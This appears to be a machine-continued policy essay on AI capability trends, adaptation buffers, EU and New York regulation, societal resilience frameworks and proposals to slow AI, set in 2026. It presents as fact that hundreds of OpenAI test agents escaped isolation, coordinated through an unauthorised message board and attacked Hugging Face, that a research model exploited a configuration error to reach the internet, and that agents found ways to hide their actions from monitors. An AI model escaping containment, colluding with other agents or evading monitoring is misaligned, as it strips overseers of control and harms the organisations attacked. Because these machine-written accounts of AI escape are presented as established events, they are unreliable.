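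Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty, so the trend among recent models is less distorted than the trend since 2023.

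Witkin argues more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are too artificial, and the sample of human testers too small and biased, for the measure to show much about AI's effects on the world. The problem with the testers affects estimates of how capable AI is more than estimates of how fast it is improving. If they all took twice as long as they should have, correcting for this would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The artificial tasks are a more serious problem, because progress on tidy problems might not carry over to untidy ones.

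METR's latest results support part of this criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Regulators would like help designing such tests, but for now institutions cannot use AI to speed up this part of their work.

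The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking ability in the same way but requires an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Two models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

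The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's software data. But only six of AISI's cyber tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without this limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

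Capabilities can also increase sharply without a new product. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. Only the later version completed both attacks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one network and 3 of 10 on the other. The networks had no active defenders, so these results overstate the danger to a well-protected company. But they suggest that a regulator who tests a model only when it first appears could miss an important change.

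Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

The same progress can appear as a straight line on one chart and an exponential on another. If task length doubles every 4.2 months while Epoch AI's index gains 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to a gain of about 5 points. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before comparing them with its index. Neither measure shows how much new work each doubling creates for institutions.

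### Is the pace feeding on itself?

Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The pace has been steady since then, which looks more like a single increase than a continuing acceleration. If AI were speeding up its own development in a self-sustaining way, the pace should keep rising.

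METR has tested the mechanism more directly by comparing what people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement. The test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates very roughly that each 1% gain took $2,500 of labour. Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, each with up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models achieved no gain distinguishable from random noise.

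This is one contest, and the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. Newer models may also do better. Still, an AI system that could drive its own progress should be able to beat volunteers at a task like this.

Company data suggest the same. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Anthropic may be the exception, as Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Even a twofold speed-up would sustain itself only if the faster progress increased the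 speed-up further, to threefold and then fourfold. Sienicki and Sienicki add that when one step gets faster, experiments, hardware and computing budgets can still delay the whole cycle.

Firms are even slower to hand work to AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart will not by itself persuade them to. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share that saw any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Human control depends partly on whether essential services can run without AI, which depends more on how far AI has been adopted than on what the best model can do. Slow adoption therefore gives more time to guard against gradual displacement.

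Slow adoption by companies offers much less protection against misuse, because a gang that wants to attack a hospital does not have to wait for the average company to trust AI.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a way to use the time before dangerous capabilities spread. She starts from the falling cost of matching any given level of AI. The best model at any moment is expensive, but within a couple of years an ordinary computer may be able to do what once needed a world-class data centre. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

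Toner therefore doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. They can use the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can repair software, train power grid operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

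Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, trail the best closed models, and that lag gives a rough estimate of the buffer. Several groups have measured it.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
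| AISI, two models from 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The best open-weight model it covers, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but on simulated network attacks it only matched one from the previous November. AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed, but Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

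Epoch's general figure is also less precise than it looks. In May, open models were four months behind and 8 points behind on its index, but 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures probably differ because the best closed models advance in jumps, so a new one can overtake an open model by a wide margin in a single day.

A reasonable working estimate is that there is a buffer of four to seven months before open models match the leading models' cyber abilities. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, so on that estimate open models would match them between August and November. AISI warns that the past lag may not predict how soon open models match jumps as large as these.

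The buffer can also last longer for attackers without expensive hardware, which an open model may still need. Epoch AI finds that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier. But once an open model has a capability, using it is often cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later.

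Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, repair safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is one of the three powers that define the basin of human control, and its loss is permanent for that model. But defenders get the same tools, and they can adapt a model to their own systems without sending confidential data to its developer.

Sometimes there is no buffer. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. An attacker can find the flaw a fix repairs by comparing the code before and after the fix. The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it gives attackers time to do this, so shortening that delay would help those users more than a longer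 open-weight lag would.

Toner does not extend her argument to loss of control. She writes that societies have long experience with powerful tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than people. A simpler reason not to extend it is that an AI system can act against its developer's wishes from inside the developer's own computers, before anyone outside has access to it.

### From proposal to enforcement

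Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. The history of the European Union's AI Act supports this claim.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
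| August 2025 | Duties apply to developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines; most high-risk duties were originally due |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk duties |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission made its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponed duties include Article 14, the rule on human oversight, which will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

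For most high-risk systems, the Omnibus added 16 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Sixteen months is also two to four times the estimated buffer for cyber abilities.

But European institutions sometimes move faster. The original Act took 39 months to get from proposal to law, while the Omnibus took eight. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026, little more than four months after the Omnibus became law. Legislators can act quickly on a narrow subject when they agree, or when the amendment gives firms more time.

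Much of the remaining delay came between passing the rule and being able to enforce it. The technical standards meant to show firms how to comply were not ready, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise those firms. An earlier vote would have done little about either problem. For general-purpose models, the Act itself left a year between when the duties began and when the Commission could fine anyone who ignored them.

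New York moved faster with a narrower law, the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, which they did in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after it was introduced, which is still at least three times the estimated buffer.

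A law does not have to change with every new model, though. The RAISE Act took many months to write and pass, but it requires developers to report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning about it. Slow institutions can thus set up fast ones, and control lag then depends on the fast ones, as long as the original law covers the new problem.

Some fast institutions already exist but have little authority. AISI revised its estimate of the cyber doubling time within three months and tests some models before release, but it has no legal power to block a release. A voluntary American scheme for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, its reviewers can see a capability when it first appears in a closed model, but they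 don't examine the open models whose release would end the buffer.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage.

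| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish their investigations | 46 |

Hugging Face and OpenAI responded very quickly compared with legislation, but slowly compared with the attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, and told the public within five days. OpenAI took over a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. It moved to contain the agents once it knew about them, and later paused some of its training.

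Other victims would probably have managed less, because Hugging Face is a technology company with specialists who can start using a new AI model during an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that defences which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. Delangue is right that defenders can easily copy a good defence, but hospital staff still have to install it.

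A reporting law like New York's would not have shortened the slowest part of the response, which was the time OpenAI took to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI learned of their role on 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, twelve days after the attack began and ten days after it ended.

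## What can institutions do to make control harder to lose?

People can reduce the danger from AI by changing the AI systems or by changing the society that uses them. For the most advanced systems, developers and governments have mostly focused on the AI itself, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for adapting society as well.

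### The adaptation approach

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm AI is likely to do while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from building sea walls.

Like Toner, they argue that controlling AI itself will get harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would cover smaller and smaller developers over time, and perhaps one day private citizens.

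Harm from AI happens in five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation interrupts the last three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its files. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. *Defence* makes the emails less likely to work, for instance by training staff to spot them. *Remedy* limits the damage once the criminal is in, which the manufacturer could do by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand.

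To keep adapting, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess risks, find and compare possible responses, put the best ones in place, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle, though they acknowledge that the word has other meanings.

This is close to adaptive capacity as Walker and colleagues define it, except that Bernardi and colleagues want to reduce harm, whereas Walker and colleagues want to keep a system in a good basin. A benefits agency could reduce the harm from its AI system's mistakes by compensating people quickly, but still lose the last caseworker who could do the job without the system.

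### Loss of control to AI decision-makers

One of their three worked examples is a gradual loss of control like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI might replace company directors, policymakers or military commanders. Reliance on AI leads to more reliance, because people find the AI's work too hard to check and turn to AI auditors. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions alone on a large scale and nobody can oversee them effectively. The wider effects range from bad decisions to a permanent loss of human control.

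For avoidance, Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Their defences include requiring a human decision, as a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches, and auditing AI decisions before anyone acts on them. As a remedy, government agencies could "bust" harmful AI decision-makers, as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

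The remedy is the weakest part. A decoy file works however the criminal got in, but an agency that wants to remove an AI executive needs legal authority, staff who can recognise bad decisions, and a company that can run without the AI. A society that has lost control no longer has these. For this risk, remedy works only inside the basin of human control, so society has to rely mainly on avoidance and defence. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claims about how well any of them would work.

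Later work has mostly filled in parts of this scheme. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) covers how to measure a society's capacity. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) adds that people must be able to contest decisions made with AI. Toner's adaptation buffer adds a deadline, since defenders have to complete the cycle before a dangerous capability spreads.

There is still little sign that any of this works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar cycle of forecasting, piloting and evaluating, but finds little concrete evidence on how effective such measures are against AI risks.

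### Measures for each aspect of resilience

Avoidance, defence and remedy describe where a measure interrupts a harm. Asking which of the four aspects of resilience a measure changes helps show whether it makes control harder to lose.

An institution gains latitude when it can lose more of its staff or systems and still recover. Retained skills and working fallbacks help. If the benefits agency's staff regularly process claims by hand, with forms and instructions ready, the agency might need 300 experienced caseworkers instead of 400 to take its work back from AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend similar preparations for cyberattacks, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the power grid.

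The closest real-world cases are the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies. Neither compared doctors who kept practising unaided with doctors who stopped, so the evidence that protected practice preserves skill still comes from simulations.

Resistance comes from legal limits on what institutions may delegate. Under the AI Act's rule on human oversight, for example, a firm that has to employ overseers cannot dismiss them all, however cheap the AI becomes. Legislators postponed the rule in 2026, so it has had no effect yet, and the postponement shows that this kind of resistance lasts only as long as legislators want it to. A firm might also comply by employing someone who approves everything. A regulator could check for this by planting errors.

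Keeping AI out of critical functions reduces precariousness because it keeps a society further from the point where nobody can withdraw the AI. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2026. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. When the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, it barred them from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

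There is some evidence about how well this works, but most of it comes from OpenAI. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open routes that take more effort. In a separate review, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

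Panarchy covers coordination between firms, states and countries. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their AI systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. It is too early to tell whether the accord changes anything.

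While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, which gave the many systems it had left exposed a way to fix it.

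### Slowing AI down

All these measures change the basin of human control or a society's position in it, while slowing AI reduces the pressure. In the standard equation for rate-induced tipping, better institutions raise *m*, their ability to keep up, and slower AI lowers *r*, the speed at which conditions change.

In July 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked for American support in developing the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

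The signers wanted tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to use them yet, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They also acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

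By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face breach a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed evaluators embedded in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

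Schools, courts and regulators could have used extra time in 2023, because training a caseworker or passing a law does not depend on having a dangerous model to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then, but his argument works for research on making AI safe, not for this kind of preparation. He argues that models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

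The pauses in 2026 were much shorter than a year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first of OpenAI's two pauses. Amodei described Anthropic's delay in an essay published on 30 November, which is summarised in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it did with the time |
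|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Moved resources to safety |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Attacked its own defences with AI agents and fixed the flaws they found |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model, the stage that builds its basic abilities | At least six weeks | Moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed over 18,000 security issues |

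The companies seem to have used the time for real repairs, but almost all to their own systems. Eleven days is enough time to patch software but far too little to train an inspector. Anthropic's delay was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody else saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Tech Trenches still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

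### How much would a waiting period help?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law setting speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to develop better ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment. Anthropic exempts its safety and security research from the wait and decides which research qualifies.

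In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly little. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 km/h to 85. He imagines six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. The rule would add 14 days to each, or twelve weeks in total.

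Comparing *r* and *m* over time gives a rough idea of how much different delays would help. Suppose again that institutions start with four times the capacity they need and improve slowly, while *r* doubles with each new model. A new model normally takes four months, and any waiting period adds its full length to that.

| Delay | When *r* overtakes *m* |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 14 days after every model | 11.4 months |
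| A single pause of six weeks | 11.7 months |
| 60 days after every model | 16.4 months |
| 90 days after every model | 20 months |

These are best cases, because people and older models would keep improving AI during the wait. Häggström is right that 14 days achieves very little. The longer waiting periods achieve much more, because they recur with every model and so slow the doubling. But *r* still overtakes *m* eventually, because each wait ends after a fixed number of days whether or not institutions are ready.

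A rule that made progress wait for safeguards could avoid this. OpenAI proposed one on the day Amodei's second essay came out. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. If someone could reliably judge what was sufficient, and developers stopped when they fell short, *r* could not outpace *m* for long.

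Anthropic once made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models. It pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge therefore stopped applying when competitors are close, which is when the prisoner's dilemma predicts it would fail. OpenAI says that its September pause also hurt its competitive position, and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

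### The American government's objections

Amodei accepts that voluntary promises are not enough and wants a law. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should set standards in the meantime. But the American government opposes a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after the September essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. According to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026), he said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

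Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, gives rivalry with China as the main reason, adds that Congress is divided, and thinks a significant safety law is unlikely before a major incident. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's lead is large enough to weaken this objection, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer matters because a treaty could address the concern about China but not the view that a pause is wrong in itself.

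David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suspects Anthropic of trying to hurt its competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model trained with 10^25 calculations. The leading models use about a hundred times as many. Under such a law, a start-up that adapted an open model of that size might have to follow all the rules written for the largest companies.

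If Sacks has described the proposal correctly, this is a good reason to raise the threshold but a much weaker reason to reject waiting periods, which could apply only to the companies with the most capable models. Bernardi and colleagues had made the same point about fixed thresholds, and thought rules based on how a model compares with the best ones would stay workable for longer.

### Using AI to adapt faster

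If governments will not slow AI, institutions have to adapt faster. In the race between *r* and *m*, better institutions kept their lead indefinitely without a slowdown only if their capacity compounded as fast as the pressure from AI. Hiring and legislation rarely compound, but tools that improve whenever AI improves might.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to build defensive AI and give defenders access to it. Defenders who get the best models first could use the adaptation buffer to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, discovered the flaw in Brotli during an exercise in which AI agents attacked its systems. Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

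In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, people can no longer check AI's work, so they rely on AI auditors. The danger is that an institution's capacity would then depend on the technology it is supposed to control. The auditor may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks, and METR found that AI is still poor at designing new tests.

The danger of relying on AI depends largely on what remains when someone switches it off. Once people have installed the repair to Brotli, it protects them even if they never use AI again, but an AI system that reviews every decision of a benefits agency protects people only while it runs. Institutions can use AI fairly freely to find flaws, draft simpler procedures or train recruits, because people keep the results, but they should be more careful about using it for continuous supervision.

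Even continuous supervision can be safe if the institution keeps its staff. Suppose a regulator's 100 inspectors can check 1,000 decisions a week, and an AI auditor raises that to 10,000. If the auditor fails, the inspectors can still check 1,000, but only 300 if the regulator has cut their number to 30 to save money. By then, other agencies may also have handed many more decisions to AI because they trusted the regulator to catch the mistakes.

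## Can adaptive capacity be measured, and does it last under pressure?

A government that wants more adaptive capacity has to know roughly how much it has and whether its spending adds to it. But it is much harder to measure how well a whole country could adapt to AI than to count a regulator's inspectors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which independent experts summarise the scientific evidence for governments, says societal resilience plays a critical role in managing harm from AI. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report favours stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments still have to decide how much to spend on each. Research is also at an early stage. The Singapore AI Safety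 Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a list of international research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience alongside its chapters on assessing, building and controlling AI systems.

The International AI Safety Report also gives a reason to expect too little investment in resilience (recounted in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The benefits are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for them. For example, a hospital that publishes the details of an AI failure warns other hospitals but gets bad press for it.

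### Scoring a country

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues designed the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* to measure how well a country could handle risks from AI. They sort indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources for getting through a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium and long term. Their prototype covers two kinds of AI-assisted attack.

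| Group | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use, share of firms attacked | Hospital beds, infant mortality, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response centres, number of security specialists, how widely people install software fixes | Emergency plans, trained responders, stocks of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for infrastructure, public understanding of AI | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, sharing of information about threats, long-term planning |

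Walker and colleagues define adaptive capacity as an ability that people have, but most of the indicators in the last row count measures that a country has already taken. A country that passed a good security law ten years ago but could not agree on one today would still score well.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Several of the figures they found for the same topic give opposite impressions.

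| Topic | Encouraging figure | Worrying figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Fifth in the world for capacity on the Global Health Security Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD group of mostly rich countries |
| Cybersecurity | In the top tier of a United Nations agency's index | 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |
| Oversight of risky biological research | Second in the world | No duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA |
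| Trained staff | Full marks for the number of epidemiologists | No chemical and biological health course in the military's health command since 2012 |

Both cybersecurity figures could be right if Australia has good plans that its departments don't follow. In that case, the 15% figure is more informative because it measures what departments do.

The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined how much resilience would be enough or scored any other country for comparison. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether other countries are worse. For example, Australia ranked second for oversight of biological research with a score of 50%.

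Some of the proxies are also weak. The framework uses the number of programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to estimate how many cybersecurity professionals a country has, although most programmers do not defend networks. In the Australian table, the country's chemical and biological response plan has a B− measured against NATO's standard, a grade that apparently came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

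Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score. They concluded that Australia might need better medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used for weapons, training for attacks, government cybersecurity and more cybersecurity staff. These are reasonable things to look into, but they do not show whether Australia is ready for more capable AI.

They also considered a category for loss of control over AI, but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were underdeveloped. They suggest that later versions could cover the loss of human skills. Until then, a country could score highly even if its benefits agency had no staff left who could work without AI.

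### What happens to transformation

Gandhi and colleagues distinguish *transformative capacity*, which includes the ability to change institutions fundamentally, but count it as part of adaptive capacity for now. Most of their examples are AI tools, such as systems that monitor cyber threats or give early warning of disease. The Australian table's entries under this heading include a software plug-in that lets businesses share data on cyberattacks.

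A plug-in like this may be very useful, but it protects the existing system, whereas the Zimbabwean ranchers who gave up cattle for wildlife tourism replaced theirs. If one score covers both kinds of change, a country with many new security tools but no ability to replace a failing institution looks the same as a country with fewer tools and a record of successful reform.

The examples also create a problem for human control. A government that adopts AI for continuous monitoring improves its score for transformative capacity, but it may come to depend on that AI, and the framework would not measure that dependence.

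### Scoring a company

Simons and colleagues reverse the framework by asking how a company's decisions affect the resilience of society, rather than how resilient a country is when the company releases its AI there. They look at companies that supply AI agents, whether or not those companies train their own models.

To choose indicators, they took the high-priority recommendations from a 2026 guide on managing the risks of AI agents, published by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They sorted these into the framework's categories and added two indicators to fill gaps, for a total of 16. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matches, and kept 142 excerpts as evidence.

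| Category | Indicators | What Microsoft's documents contained |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (4) | How widely the company deploys agents, how much they may do alone, whether it presents them as workers, limits on their use | Plans for wide use and growing autonomy, talk of "digital workers", many sensitive uses that need internal notification but are not banned |
| Coping (4) | Stopping an agent quickly, recording what it does, sending risky decisions to people, repairing harm | Strong on records, but no commitment to an emergency shutdown and no clear promise to compensate people |
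| Adaptive (6) | Identities for agents, reporting of incidents, rewards for finding flaws, risk thresholds, testing, attacks by outside testers | Strong on identities and testing, thin on incident reports |
| Transformative, within adaptive (2) | Defensive tools for others, controls for customers | Well covered |

Microsoft's documents were most detailed where resilience was also good for its products. Microsoft can sell security tools, and its customers want to know which agent did what. The documents were weaker where a commitment could cost the company money or restrict what it does, such as a duty to compensate people or a fixed limit on what it will release. One would expect this if the benefits of resilience go mostly to others, but the evidence comes from one company, and Simons and colleagues do not generalise from it.

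Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much, which makes the gaps more informative. But the documents are Microsoft's own account of itself, and the researchers could not check whether the company does what it describes. It may also take precautions it has not published. They assume that undisclosed measures are less likely to exist, which is plausible for measures that would make the company look good.

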